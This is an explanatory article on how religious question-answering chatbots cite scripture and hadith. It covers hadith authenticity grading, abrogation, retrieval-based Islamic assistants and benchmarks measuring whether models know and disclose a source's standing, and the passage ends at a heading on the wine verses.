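# Authenticity and authority of sources cited by religious question-answering models

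## How a citation can support an answer and still lack standing

Religious question-answering models are language models that people consult about scripture, doctrine, religious law and worship. Some are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others are specialist assistants that combine a general model with a library of religious texts. Many of their answers cite sources such as a verse, a papal letter or a hadith (a report of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or approved). A cited passage can match an answer's claim exactly and still have very little standing, which is the weight that a religious tradition gives a source. Standing depends on whether the source is authentic, whether it is still in force, whether it belongs to the canon (the books that a community accepts) and where it ranks among authorities.

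Suppose someone asks a chatbot what Islam says about learning. The chatbot answers that Islam tells Muslims to go to great lengths for knowledge, and it cites the Prophet: "Seek knowledge, even unto China." The saying is famous, and according to Utrecht Religie Forum's *Seeking Knowledge unto China*, Chinese scholars and politicians quote it very often to show a bond between China and the Islamic world.

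The report's words fit the claim well, but several hadith critics, the scholars who judge whether a report really goes back to the Prophet, graded it weak or worse. The Mufti of Federal Territory's *Irsyad al-Hadith Series 18*, published by a Malaysian religious authority, lists their verdicts. Al-Bayhaqi, who included the report in one of his collections in the eleventh century, called its text famous and its chain of narrators weak. Al-Sakhawi and al-Zurqani also graded it weak, while Ibn Hibban called it baseless, and Ibn al-Jawzi and al-Shawkani called it fabricated. *Fabricating Holiness* (2025), a study of religious misinformation on Arabic social media, defines a weak hadith as one that lacks acceptable evidence that it comes from the Prophet, and a fabricated hadith as one with strong evidence against it. The mufti's office settled on "too weak", and noted that al-Suyuti thought the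 number of routes of transmission might raise the report to "good".

A more serious dissent comes from Haddad, who in *Seek Knowledge as far as China* grades the saying fair (his word for the grade "good") and lists scholars who rejected the charge of forgery. He traces that charge to Ibn al-Qaysarani, who died in 1113, though Ibn Hibban had called the saying baseless more than a century before. Haddad also grants that several of the favourable gradings he quotes belong to a different saying, "Seeking knowledge is an obligation upon every Muslim." Without those, the only scholar he names as calling the China wording fair is al-Fattani, in sixteenth-century India. A chatbot that presents the saying as the Prophet's words without comment therefore follows a small minority of scholars.

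The chatbot's conclusion still holds. Haddad cites the Qur'an's instruction to pray for more knowledge (20:114), and the saying about obligation is better supported than the one about China, although al-Nawawi graded it weak as well. A fact-checker who looked only at whether Islam encourages learning would find nothing wrong, even though the reader now probably has a false belief about what Muhammad said.

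### Answering from memory and answering by retrieval

A language model learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and it uses those patterns to write its answers piece by piece. When it answers from memory, it consults no document. It produces a citation the same way it produces the rest of the sentence, because a reference of that kind is likely at that point. The reference is often right, especially where the training text repeats it thousands of times, but it can also be entirely made up.

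WS-DL's *Large Language Models (LLMs) are hallucinating in Arabic about the Quran* (2025), a post on a research group's blog, describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT cited particular chapters and verses for text that the Qur'an does not contain. In other answers it put the words of real verses in the wrong order, or correctly quoted verses that had nothing to do with the question. The post reports that GPT-4o made none of these errors when the experiment was repeated in January 2025. That is encouraging, but the Qur'an is probably the easiest text for a model to quote from memory, since it has one standard text that countless websites copy, whereas hadith circulate in many wordings and collections.

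The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model first searches a collection of texts and then answers from the passages it finds. In *Ansari*, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) describe how this works in the Islamic assistant of that name, which they run. The user's message goes to a general model (currently one of Google's Gemini models) with a list of search tools. One tool searches the Qur'an, another the hadith collections, a third an encyclopedia of Islamic law of about 18,000 pages, and a fourth an encyclopedia of Qur'an commentary. The model decides whether to search. If it does, the tool returns passages with their details attached, which for a hadith are the collection, the number and the grade (the critic's verdict). The model reads them, searches again if it needs to, up to ten times, and then writes an answer that carries over their references, so its citations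 point to texts the program has fetched.

Retrieval greatly reduces invented sources. It is less effective at ensuring that a source supports the claim it is cited for. Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, in the paper introduced below, report from a medical test called SourceCheckup that about 30% of the statements GPT-4 made with retrieval lacked support. Retrieval alone does nothing to ensure that a source has standing, because hadith collections also include weak reports. Al-Bayhaqi's collection contains one such report, the China saying, so a search of that collection for "knowledge" may well return it.

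Searching only trusted sites doesn't help much either. On IslamQA, which gathers answers from Muslim scholars, one answer calls the saying fabricated, but it quotes as evidence al-Bayhaqi, who said only that the saying was weak. Another answer on the site reports that Ibn Abd al-Barr and a few others class the saying as good because of supporting chains of transmission. A model could cite either page faithfully, so two users could get opposite verdicts from the same website.

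### Five questions about one citation

An attribution check tests whether the sources cited in an answer support its claims. A person or a model reads the passage cited for each claim and judges whether it supports the claim, meaning that it says the same thing. The China saying passes because it tells people to seek knowledge at great distance, which is what the chatbot claimed. Finding what is wrong with the citation requires separating five questions.

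1. Does the source exist? A verse that the model made up fails here, and so does a reference to a book that does not contain the passage.
2. Does the quotation match the source? A Qur'anic verse with its words in the wrong order fails.
3. Does the passage support the claim? A genuine, correctly quoted and irrelevant verse fails.
4. What standing does the source have? This one has no yes or no for an answer. The reply is a grade, a rank, or an account of who accepts the source and who does not.
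5. Does the reader learn that standing from the answer?

A checker can usually open the cited book to confirm that a passage exists, is quoted correctly and supports the answer. Checking its standing tends to require a second book, because a hadith is not usually printed with a list of those who have rejected it. Standing arguably matters most in practice. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a large test of what language models know about Islam, includes questions on hadith grades because a wrong grade can change which reports people use to derive religious rulings.

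*Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a citation check for Islamic writing. The researchers had GPT-4o, Ansari and Fanar, a model from Qatar, write an essay on each of 50 titles from Islamic blogs. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then judged the 150 essays using tools that look up Qur'anic verses and search the web. On a five-point scale for the use of sources, GPT-4o averaged 3.38, Ansari 3.32 and Fanar 1.82. These scores are a poor guide to current assistants, since Ansari alone has changed its base model several times, and the judge was itself a language model whose output one person reviewed. The judge also flagged each reference as confirmed, partially confirmed, unverified or refuted, but no flag was reserved for a hadith that is real and correctly quoted but weak. It might have deducted points for a weak hadith in its separate score for Islamic accuracy,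 but the flags would not show this.

Whether an answer discloses a source's weakness deserves a separate question, because an honest answer can properly cite a weak source. The mufti's office calls the China saying too weak, then explains what one can learn from its meaning, including that Muslims have a duty to study and that scholars have a custom of travelling for knowledge. Chatbot users often don't know how reliable the material in an answer is. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, observes that an invented answer, a weak report and a well-established legal position may all look equally authoritative to the user.

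Models can apparently report a saying's standing when someone asks for it. In *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, Holm asked three general chatbots (ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat) and one specialist retrieval system, Usul.ai, whether the China saying is authentic. All four replied that it was weak or not authentic, but the three general chatbots had problems with their sources. Le Chat relied on Reddit and on blogs, including the Living Islam site, which also hosts Haddad's defence of the saying. DeepSeek quoted an early source that does not mention China. ChatGPT named al-Khatib al-Baghdadi's *History of Baghdad*, which Holm marked as the wrong book; Haddad finds the saying in another work by the same author. Only Usul.ai got full marks. The test was very small, with one rater and one attempt per question, and Holm's prompt raised the question of authenticity. Someone who simply asks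 what Islam says about learning gives the model no such hint.

### Four ways to lack standing

Authenticity is only one of the things that can go wrong with a source. There are four kinds of defect, and they call for different remedies:

- Doubtful authenticity: most critics hold that the Prophet never said the words about China.
- No longer in force: a verse of the Qur'an (4:43) tells believers not to pray while drunk, and jurists hold that a later one (5:90) forbade wine altogether. Muslims call such a replacement abrogation.
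- Outside the canon: the Second Book of Maccabees commends prayer for the dead, but most Protestants do not accept the book as scripture.
- Low rank among authorities: a Muslim of the Hanafi school of law asks about a funeral prayer and gets the ruling of al-Shafi'i, who founded a different school.

The funeral case comes from *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of questions on which the four main Sunni schools of law may differ. The question is whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal said yes, based on two authentic hadith. Abu Hanifa and Malik said no. They knew that the Prophet had prayed this way for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, but they took this as a privilege of the Prophet alone. A checker who tested only for authenticity would pass an answer based on these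 hadith, even though the ruling would be wrong for a Hanafi.

Canon and rank therefore depend on who is asking, unlike the standing of the drunkenness verse. Second Maccabees is a fine citation for a Catholic, and al-Shafi'i's ruling is the right one for a Shafi'i. An assistant that does not know its user's community can avoid the mistake only by asking or by naming the community whose source it is using.

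### "A report says" and "Islam teaches"

How much standing a source needs depends on the sentence it has to carry. Compare two:

*A report says that Muslims should seek knowledge even in China.*

*Islam teaches that Muslims should seek knowledge even in China.*

The same passage of al-Bayhaqi can be cited for either sentence. It is enough for the first, which claims only that such a report exists, and would be enough even if every critic had called the report a forgery. The second sentence makes a claim about a religion, so it needs a source that the religion treats as binding or at least reliable, and most scholars who have examined the China saying do not consider it binding or reliable. A sentence between these two, "The Prophet said that Muslims should seek knowledge even in China," makes a claim about history and is only as reliable as the chain of narrators.

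Chatbots easily replace the modest sentence with the ambitious one, which is shorter, sounds more helpful, and is what the user asked for. Kadous and colleagues treat a similar change, presenting a minority opinion as the mainstream one, as a substantive error even when the answer sounds right, and Ansari's written instructions tell the model to avoid it. It could be argued that the passage doesn't support the ambitious sentence, so a separate idea of standing is unnecessary. Whether or not that is correct, someone has to look up what the critics said.

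### The people who ask

In *Catholic chat bot*, a report on the US bishops' conference (USCCB) website, Matthew Harvey Sanders says the company he founded built Magisterium AI, a Catholic assistant, after learning that Catholics were already asking ChatGPT doctrinal questions. It is hard to establish how many people use it, and the figures reported here all come from the company. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) gave the company's claim of up to 100,000 monthly users. In Mint's *AI is changing religion and religions are trying to change AI*, Sanders claims millions of users across 190 countries. Forbes Croatia's *Ovaj startup razvija katoličku verziju ChatGPT-a* reports him saying that the service has reached millions, which suggests a running total and would reconcile the figures.

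Ansari is smaller and better documented. Kadous and colleagues count more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages between June 2023 and March 2026. They report an average of about 290 a day, which must describe recent use, since the average over the whole period is about 140. Roughly 65% of the answers cite primary sources. Ahmad's survey lists sixteen other Islamic services, several of which disclose little or nothing about their sources. It is unclear how many people take such questions to general chatbots instead; Atif and colleagues say "many" but give no number.

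Kadous and colleagues sorted a random sample of 10,000 Ansari conversations by hand and found that questions about practice were about as common as questions about understanding. Users asked what to do about anaesthesia during a fast, or whether they could eat from a shared platter. Sanders designed Magisterium AI as a research tool for converts, students, scholars and priests, but he noticed that users were asking it moral and personal questions within three weeks of its launch. People who ask such questions may well act on the answer, and few are likely to look up the source first.

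## How hadith are graded, and how well models know the grades

The critics who rejected the China saying were applying a method that scholars had developed over centuries. Scholars needed it because, according to *Fabricating Holiness*, people were forging hadith for political gain as early as 25 years after Muhammad's death, and honest narrators also forgot words and mixed up names. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026), which borrows the method for AI knowledge bases, dates the method's main concepts to between the eighth and thirteenth centuries.

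### From a chain to a grade

A hadith has two parts, the isnad (the chain of people who passed it on) and the matn (the text of the report). In the first report in al-Bukhari's collection, which Sunni Muslims generally regard as the most reliable, the isnad starts with al-Bukhari, who heard the report from al-Humaydi, who heard it from Sufyan. It continues back through Yahya ibn Sa'id, Muhammad ibn Ibrahim and Alqama ibn Waqqas, each of whom heard it from the next, to the caliph Umar, who was quoting the Prophet. The matn is the quotation, "Actions are judged by intentions."

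To grade this hadith, a critic first has to identify its narrators. Two famous scholars of the period were called Sufyan, and chains of narration often give only that name. Here it refers to Sufyan ibn Uyayna, because the student in the chain, al-Humaydi, studied with him. The critic then looks up each narrator in biographical dictionaries, which collect earlier critics' opinions of the narrators' honesty and memory, and compares the hadith with other versions of it.

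To count as authentic, a report has to meet five conditions. Ibn al-Salah set them out in a thirteenth-century handbook that became a standard text:

1. The chain is continuous, so every narrator received the report directly from the one before. Critics check this against dates of death, journeys and lists of teachers.
2. Every narrator is upright, which means honest and of good religious character.
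3. Every narrator is precise, whether from memory or from written notes. Critics tested this mainly by comparing a narrator's versions with those of other students of the same teacher.
4. The report is not anomalous: it does not contradict what more reliable narrators transmitted.
5. The report has no hidden defect, a fault that shows up only when someone lays many versions side by side. A narrator may, for instance, have credited the Prophet with a remark that one of his companions made.

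Raja describes hidden defects as faults in the content of a hadith whose chain looks sound, though classical critics found many of them in the chain itself. Even a chain of excellent narrators does not guarantee that the text is authentic, and critics distinguish between a sound chain and a sound hadith.

A report that meets all five conditions is authentic. If it meets them except that a narrator was somewhat less precise, critics call it good, and jurists can still base rulings on it. If it fails a condition, it is weak. It is fabricated if it depends on a known forger or if its text shows that it was invented. Critics grade the whole chain by its least reliable narrator, so a report with five excellent narrators and one forgetful one is weak.

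The grade "weak" is broad enough to include both a report from an honest man whose memory failed in old age and a report from someone critics suspected of lying. Much of the disagreement described below comes from using one word for both.

### How several weak chains can add up

Suppose a report is weak because one narrator had a poor memory, and a critic then finds the same report with a different chain that is weak for a similar reason. Two forgetful people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so critics may raise the report to "good". They call a report graded this way "good through others".

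Raja cites a model called HadithRank that quantifies this. If each of *n* independent chains has a probability *p* of being wrong, they are all wrong with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.4, the chance of error is 40% with one chain, 16% with two and about 6% with three.

The calculation assumes that the chains are independent. If three chains all pass through the same forgetful teacher, his mistake will appear in all three and the chance of error stays near 40%. A forger could also attach a new chain to a text that was already circulating, so ten chains with a forger in each may add no evidence. Critics therefore generally let chains with mild weaknesses, such as a narrator's poor memory or a missing link, strengthen one another, but not chains with serious weaknesses.

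This helps explain the split over the China saying. Al-Suyuti thought its many routes might raise it to "good". Critics who called it baseless or fabricated evidently gave those routes little or no weight.

A hadith can be graded authentic without many chains of transmission. Critics grade the report about intentions authentic even though it has only one reliable chain from Umar to Yahya ibn Sa'id, after whom many people transmitted it.

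### Why critics disagree

When scholars grade the same hadith differently, it is most often because they disagree about how reliable its narrators are. They disagree, for example, about Ibn Ishaq, who wrote the most influential early biography of the Prophet. Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, denounced him as a liar, while Shu'ba, an equally respected critic, praised him as a master of hadith. A later scholar who sides with Malik will mark down every chain of narrators that includes Ibn Ishaq.

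Critics also differ about how much evidence they need that a chain of narrators is continuous. Al-Bukhari wanted some sign that two neighbouring narrators had met. Muslim, who compiled the second most respected Sunni collection, was satisfied if they lived at the same time and could have met. Jurists disagreed about reports in which someone from the generation after the Prophet's companions quotes the Prophet but leaves out the companion who told him. Malik and Abu Hanifa were willing to use such reports, but al-Shafi'i wanted supporting evidence first.

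A hadith's grade also depends on the critic's temperament. Ibn al-Jawzi compiled a large book of hadith he judged to be forged, and later critics complained that some were only weak. Al-Suyuti wrote a long reply to the book. The two men also disagree over the China saying.

Sunni and Shia Muslims rely on different narrators and collections, so some of their verdicts differ completely. In *Fabricating Holiness*, a Shia scholar reviewed the 62 reports that appeared most often in the paper's data, all of which Sunni websites list as fabricated, and accepted 15 of them. A model that calls one of those 15 "fabricated" without saying by whose standard therefore misinforms a Shia user about their own tradition.

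Some historians go further and doubt the whole method. Raja mentions Joseph Schacht and G. H. A. Juynboll, who questioned whether chains of narrators can authenticate reports in the way the critics believed. Their doubts concern what Muhammad really said. A report's standing depends instead on how much weight Muslims give it, and the critics' verdicts remain the relevant evidence for that.

### Weak hadith for encouragement

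Scholars disagree about whether Muslims may use weak hadith at all. A common view is that weak hadith can encourage good deeds but cannot establish law. Ahmad ibn Hanbal, among other early scholars, reportedly applied strict standards to reports about what is lawful or forbidden and looser ones to reports about rewards. Al-Nawawi even claimed that scholars agreed that Muslims may act on weak hadith in matters of virtuous deeds.

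The argument for this is that little is lost if the report turns out to be false, since someone who gives more to charity because of a doubtful saying, for example, has still given to charity.

Opponents reply that using a weak report to encourage an act is already a legal ruling, because "recommended" is one of the five categories into which Islamic jurisprudence sorts acts (obligatory, recommended, neutral, disliked and forbidden). It is also a claim to know what God rewards. Abu Bakr ibn al-Arabi reportedly rejected weak hadith for all purposes, and al-Albani, the best-known hadith critic of the twentieth century, argued for the same. Ibn Taymiyya was more moderate, holding that a weak report can give people another reason to do something already recommended on better evidence, but cannot make a new act recommended.

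Ibn Hajar, a fifteenth-century critic, allowed the practice under three conditions. The hadith must not be severely weak, an established principle must already cover the act, and the person acting must not be certain that the Prophet said the words. The China saying meets the second condition because Islam already recommends learning. Authorities disagree on whether it meets the first, and it would fail for the mufti's office in Malaysia, which called it "too weak".

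A chatbot is most likely to break the third condition. Ibn al-Salah told writers who quote a weak report without its chain to use a phrase such as "it is related that" instead of "the Prophet said". A model that introduces a weak report with "the Prophet said" gives the user the certainty that Ibn Hajar wanted to rule out. So even under the more lenient view, a weak hadith needs different wording from an authentic one.

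### The hadith of Mu'adh

Grades don't always settle how much authority a report has. One report says that when the Prophet sent Mu'adh ibn Jabal to Yemen, he asked him how he would judge the cases that came to him. Mu'adh said that he would judge by the Book of God, and if he found nothing there, by the practice of the Prophet. If he found nothing there either, he would form his own judgement and spare no effort. The Prophet praised God for this answer.

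Books on Islamic legal theory cite this exchange constantly. It supports ijtihad, the reasoning by which a jurist decides a case that the texts leave open, and it ranks the sources of law.

The Mu'adh hadith has a poor chain of transmission. Abu Dawud and al-Tirmidhi, who compiled two of the six main Sunni collections, both trace it through al-Harith ibn Amr, who attributed it to some companions of Mu'adh from Hims. Critics know almost nothing about al-Harith, and they cannot assess his sources because he does not name them. Al-Tirmidhi commented that he knew the report only through this chain, which he did not consider continuous. Al-Bukhari also judged it unsound, as did Ibn Hazm in the eleventh century and al-Albani in the twentieth.

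The hadith's defenders made two arguments. One, from Ibn al-Qayyim, was that a group of unnamed students of Mu'adh was better evidence than one named student would have been, since none of them was known as a liar. This is weaker than it looks, because we know what the group said only through al-Harith, who is himself unknown.

The other argument, which al-Khatib al-Baghdadi made, is that the report is sound because generations of scholars accepted it and used it as proof. Scholars accept a few other reports on this basis. But jurists had an obvious reason to like a hadith that authorised their work, so their acceptance may be evidence about the doctrine more than about what the Prophet said. Ibn al-Jawzi granted that jurists rely on the report and that its meaning may be right, but denied that it was established.

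The doctrine would still have support without it. According to a report that both al-Bukhari and Muslim include, a judge earns two rewards for reasoning his way to the right answer and one for an honest mistake.

A language model needs to treat this hadith differently depending on the claim it is making. Jurists do cite the Prophet's exchange with Mu'adh to support independent reasoning, and it would be strange to leave the report out of an answer about legal theory. But many critics reject the historical claim that the Prophet told Mu'adh to use his own judgement. An assistant whose database only labels the report "weak" might omit both claims, while one that goes by how often scholars quote it might assert both.

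### What IslamicMMLU measured

The largest published test of whether models know hadith grades is part of *IslamicMMLU*. Between December 2025 and March 2026 its researchers gave 26 models 4,000 multiple-choice questions about hadith, in Arabic. About 1,000 of them asked for a report's grade. The other three groups, of 1,000 questions each, asked the model to name the collection that a report comes from, to fill in a missing word, and to choose the chapter in which a report appears. These are the percentages of correct answers for seven of the models, where guessing would give 25:

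| Model | Collection | Missing word | Chapter | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.4 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 82.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.7 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 81.8 | 89.9 | 76.7 |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 62.8 | 97.6 | 83.7 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4 | 55.2 | 69.0 | 83.9 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 37.9 | 49.8 | 63.3 | 15.5 |

Grading was the hardest of the four tasks for 25 of the 26 models, all but GPT-4. The paper's text twice describes chapter classification as the hardest, but its results contradict this. The headings and caption of the results label the columns the same way, so the mistake is probably in the text.

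Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got about one grade in six wrong. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were effectively tied, since with 1,000 questions chance alone can move a score by two or three points. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on the benchmark's Qur'an questions (98.0% against 71.3%), but that improvement did not extend to hadith grades.

Fanar-Sadiq, a retrieval-based Islamic assistant from Qatar, ranked first of 26 at supplying missing words and twentieth at grading. Its library may have contained the texts but no usable grades, or it may have found the grades and not used them, but the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

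GPT-3.5-turbo did worse than guessing. A model that always gave the same grade would get about a quarter of the questions right if the four grades were equally common. Any reply other than a single valid letter counted as wrong, which may explain some of the shortfall.

### Problems with the grading questions

The researchers removed the chain of narrators from every report before writing the questions. This made sense for the task of naming the collection, because the narrators' names would have given the answer away. In the grading task, however, it removed most of the evidence that a critic would use. No critic could grade "Actions are judged by intentions" from those words alone, because the same words could come with a sound chain or a forged one. A model can answer only by recalling what people have said about the report, so the task measures knowledge of the report's reputation, which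 is useful to a chatbot's users, rather than the ability to grade.

The "fabricated" reports are a more serious problem because the researchers took them from a set of Arabic poems, and a model can recognise a line of poetry as poetry without knowing anything about forged hadith. Their sample question asks for the grade of "Associate with the boor, and he will treat you roughly", which reads like a folk proverb, and the fourth option is "not a hadith" instead of "fabricated". The dangerous forgeries are those that sound like the Prophet and circulate under his name, as the China saying does.

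This probably makes the scores too high. If the four grades had equal shares of the questions and the models identified every poem correctly, Gemini 3 Flash would have got about 77% of the real hadith right, GPT-5 about 68%, and Fanar-Sadiq about 30%, which is slightly worse than guessing among the three remaining grades. These figures are rough because the paper doesn't report results by grade.

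A single accuracy score also counts all of a model's grading mistakes equally, even though some are more serious than others. Calling a good report authentic is a small error, because jurists can use reports of either grade, but calling a weak report authentic is much worse.

The test largely leaves out disputes between critics. The researchers dropped reports whose near-identical versions have different grades in different collections, which makes the answer key cleaner but removes many of the cases in which a user would most need help. In describing the task, they do not name any critic whose grades serve as the answer key. A question about the hadith of Mu'adh would have one right answer under al-Albani's grading and arguably another under al-Khatib's. A professor checked a sample of the law questions, but the researchers did not independently re-validate the hadith questions.

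In *IslamicMMLU Leaderboard*, Magdy (2026) invited others in March of that year to submit new models for scoring. The published scores are for models that their makers have since replaced, so current models may well do better. New scores would be more informative if the test replaced the poems with forgeries that people believe.

*IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, comes closer to testing the grading method itself. It has 3,465 questions drawn from 35 works of Islamic scholarship, including almost 500 on the hadith sciences. The hadith questions come from six books, among them Ibn al-Salah's handbook and al-Sakhawi's commentary on a later poem about the same subject. Some questions give the model a passage to interpret, while others are open-ended, with neither a passage nor a list of answers. A model could do well on the hadith questions without knowing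 the grade of a particular report, or the reverse, and a chatbot that discusses a disputed hadith needs both kinds of knowledge.

### Programs that grade hadith

Researchers have also trained programs specifically to sort genuine hadith from fake ones. *Pretrained Models Against Traditional Machine Learning for Detecting Fake Hadith* (2025) tested a range of classifiers on 8,544 texts, with and without their chains of narrators. AraBERT, a language model for Arabic, did best. Its F1 score, which combines how many fakes a program catches with how often it raises a false alarm, was 99.94% with chains and 98.23% without. Scores dropped further for simpler programs, such as a decision tree that fell from 99.59% to 87.89%.

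The data do not really support the researchers' conclusion that the chain is crucial for telling genuine hadith from fake ones. All 7,008 genuine texts came from al-Bukhari's collection, and all 1,536 fakes came from one website, dorar.net. In the second experiment the researchers removed chains only from the genuine texts, which suggests that the fakes had few or none. If so, a program could do very well in the first experiment just by checking whether a text starts with a list of names. In the second it could learn the style of al-Bukhari's book or the way the website formats its entries. Neither would help it recognize an authentic hadith from another collection. The researchers also counted weak reports as fake, along with forgeries.

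The paper's survey of earlier work also describes two programs that classify hadith. One learned from the order of narrators' names and classified reports as fabricated when their narrators did not appear in its training data. Hadith critics are careful to avoid this mistake of treating a report as forged because its narrators are unfamiliar. The other program judged only the text, and it was more accurate on reports about which more human annotators agreed.

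Haque and Islam (2026), in *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models*, find that programs across the field now separate the chain from the text fairly well but still have trouble working out which person a name refers to. Many older systems were built around al-Bukhari's and Muslim's collections, whose format is unusually regular. A newer dataset of 926 books shows how much more varied hadith literature is. Haque and Islam also find few studies in which experts checked the results. *Fabricating Holiness* objects that programs mostly grade texts from classical books, which scholars graded long ago, while the need is greater on social media, where people quote half a hadith in the middle of a post.

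ISNAD-Bench takes a different approach. It applies the weakest-link rule to 577,024 chains that scholars have already graded. The program looks up each narrator's rank, takes the lowest, and compares the result with the scholars' verdict. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two critics agree on 70% of chains and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

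The rule matches the scholars' verdicts with a kappa of 0.871. Shuffling the ranks at random lowers kappa to 0.047, so the agreement depends on the ranks. The critics agree with one another with a kappa of only 0.331.

The program starts from ranks that critics assigned, chiefly the twelve levels in Ibn Hajar's dictionary of narrators, so this result does not show that it grades hadith better than the critics do. Scholars also relied on the narrators' reputations when they judged the chains, so a high kappa mainly shows that they followed their own rule. The test does not cover the text of the reports, and it labels a chain "fabricated" whenever the chain contains a rejected narrator. The developer devised the conversion from twelve ranks to four grades, and no outside hadith scholar has reviewed it.

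Unknown narrators are still a problem. Treating them more leniently lowers the kappa to 0.761. Raja had a similar problem applying the rule to 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, with extraction programs as the narrators. The system was supposed to grade four of these programs from their past errors. It graded three correctly but missed the fourth, which had the highest error rate of all, because that program had appeared too rarely to be graded. Hadith critics had much the same problem with al-Harith ibn Amr.

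### Whether answers mention a grade

A model's knowledge of a hadith's grade helps the user only if the answer includes the grade. In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) collected ordinary answers that people in Australia and the United Kingdom got from assistants of their own choice. The assistants were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Dola AI. The researchers wrote 50 questions and based their conclusions on the 25 for which they had complete responses. One was "What is the Hadith on seeking knowledge?", which might bring up the saying about seeking knowledge even in China.

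Many answers cited a hadith without its number or grade, typically stating only that it was in al-Bukhari's or Muslim's collection. Outright invention was rare by comparison. On a five-point scale, the assistants scored about 3.0 for explaining hadith and about 4.4 for interpreting the Qur'an. For completeness of citations, Gemini got 3.8, Claude 3.2 and ChatGPT 3.0.

An informed Sunni reader can largely infer the grade when an answer names al-Bukhari, who meant to include only authentic reports. Several of the answers cited the report about intentions, where leaving out the grade does no harm. But a newcomer may not know how al-Bukhari's collection differs from al-Bayhaqi's, and without a hadith number even an expert has to search for the report before trusting the attribution.

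Akbar and colleagues describe the problem better than they measure it. They use words such as "common" and "frequent" where a count would have been more useful, and they do not separate weak hadith from authentic ones. An especially valuable figure would be how often an assistant that cites a weak report also calls it weak. Measuring this would require a list of questions that tend to elicit weak hadith, and someone to check each answer against the hadith critics' grades.

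### Forged hadith online

Models learn much of what they know about hadith from the internet, where fabricated hadith are common. *Fabricating Holiness* searched Twitter in the spring of 2023 for 2,452 hadith that Islamic websites had identified as fabricated. It found 269 of them, in 25,809 posts from more than 20,000 accounts. A second list, from the website Islamweb, produced another 9,360 posts.

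Very few people objected. The researchers found that 118 replies to the first set of posts used one of the standard phrases for rejecting a hadith, about one for every 219 posts. The second set had 86 such replies, or one for every 109 posts. The real number of objections is probably somewhat higher, because people can express doubt in other words. They can also post a warning without replying to anyone, and the researchers found many of these when they searched for the phrases directly.

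The study did not look at training data, and developers rarely publish enough detail to check whether these posts are in it. If a model learns from text like this, its training data will contain a popular forgery introduced with "the Prophet said" far more often than a correction. The data will probably include the corrections too, because the websites that catalogue forgeries are public. But those pages usually begin with someone asking whether a hadith is authentic, which may be why the chatbots in Holm's small test called the China saying weak when he asked the same question.

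## Abrogated verses and reports

An authentic hadith can still lead to a wrong answer if its instruction was later replaced. Muslim's collection includes a report in which the Prophet tells people to perform ablution, the ritual washing before prayer, after eating food that fire has touched. His companion Jabir reports that the Prophet's last practice was to pray after such a meal without washing again. Most jurists concluded that the later practice replaced the earlier instruction. A chatbot that found only the first report could tell a user to wash after every cooked meal and cite an authentic hadith in support.

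A hadith's grade does not show whether it has been abrogated, because the grade concerns only whether the Prophet said the words. A verse of the Qur'an can also be abrogated, even though Muslims do not question its authenticity.

### When one text replaces another

Kamali's *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence* defines abrogation (naskh) as the suspension or replacement of one ruling by a later ruling in a separate text. Scholars generally hold that abrogation ended with the Prophet's death, whereas popes still revise Catholic teaching, and later authorities in Jewish law often prevail over earlier ones. Scholars still disagree about which texts abrogation affected.

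Before jurists declare that one text abrogates another, they try to reconcile the apparent disagreement, for instance by reading one text as a general rule and the other as an exception. Only rulings can be abrogated, not God's attributes, basic moral truths or accounts of past events. The replacing text must also be later than the text it replaces and about as well attested.

Jurists disagree about whether the Qur'an and the Prophet's practice can abrogate each other. Most hold that they can, and point out that the Prophet had Muslims pray towards Jerusalem until Qur'an 2:144 changed the direction to Mecca. Al-Shafi'i held that only the Qur'an can abrogate the Qur'an, and only the Prophet's practice can abrogate his practice.

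Establishing which text is later is difficult because the Qur'an is not in chronological order. Kamali explains that jurists accept only reliable reports as evidence of the order, not their own reasoning about which rule ought to have come first. The easiest cases are those where the order is given in the text itself, as in a hadith where the Prophet says that he used to forbid visits to graves and now allows them. For most verses, jurists depend on what companions remembered about when a passage was revealed. The eleventh-century scholar al-Wāhidī collected such reports in *Asbāb al-Nuzūl* (English translation 2008). A claim of abrogation is therefore often no more reliable than the hadith that dates the two texts.

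Classical scholars distinguish three types:

- The ruling lapses but the words stay in the Qur'an. This is by far the most common type. Muslims still recite the verse, and can do so in prayer, but do not apply its ruling.
- The words disappear but the ruling stays. The caliph Umar reportedly said that the Qur'an once contained a verse on stoning married adulterers. The present text has only a hundred lashes (24:2), yet classical jurists kept stoning for married people.
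- Both disappear. The Prophet's widow Aisha reportedly said that a verse once made ten breastfeedings the number that creates a bar to marriage, before another reduced it to five.

Kamali considers the evidence for the second and third types inconclusive, although most scholars accept that they occurred. The first type is the main danger for a chatbot, because the abrogated verses are still in every copy of the Qur'an. The second type can also lead to errors. For example, an answer that cites 24:2 for the classical punishment of all adulterers misstates classical law, even if it quotes the verse correctly.

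### The wine verses

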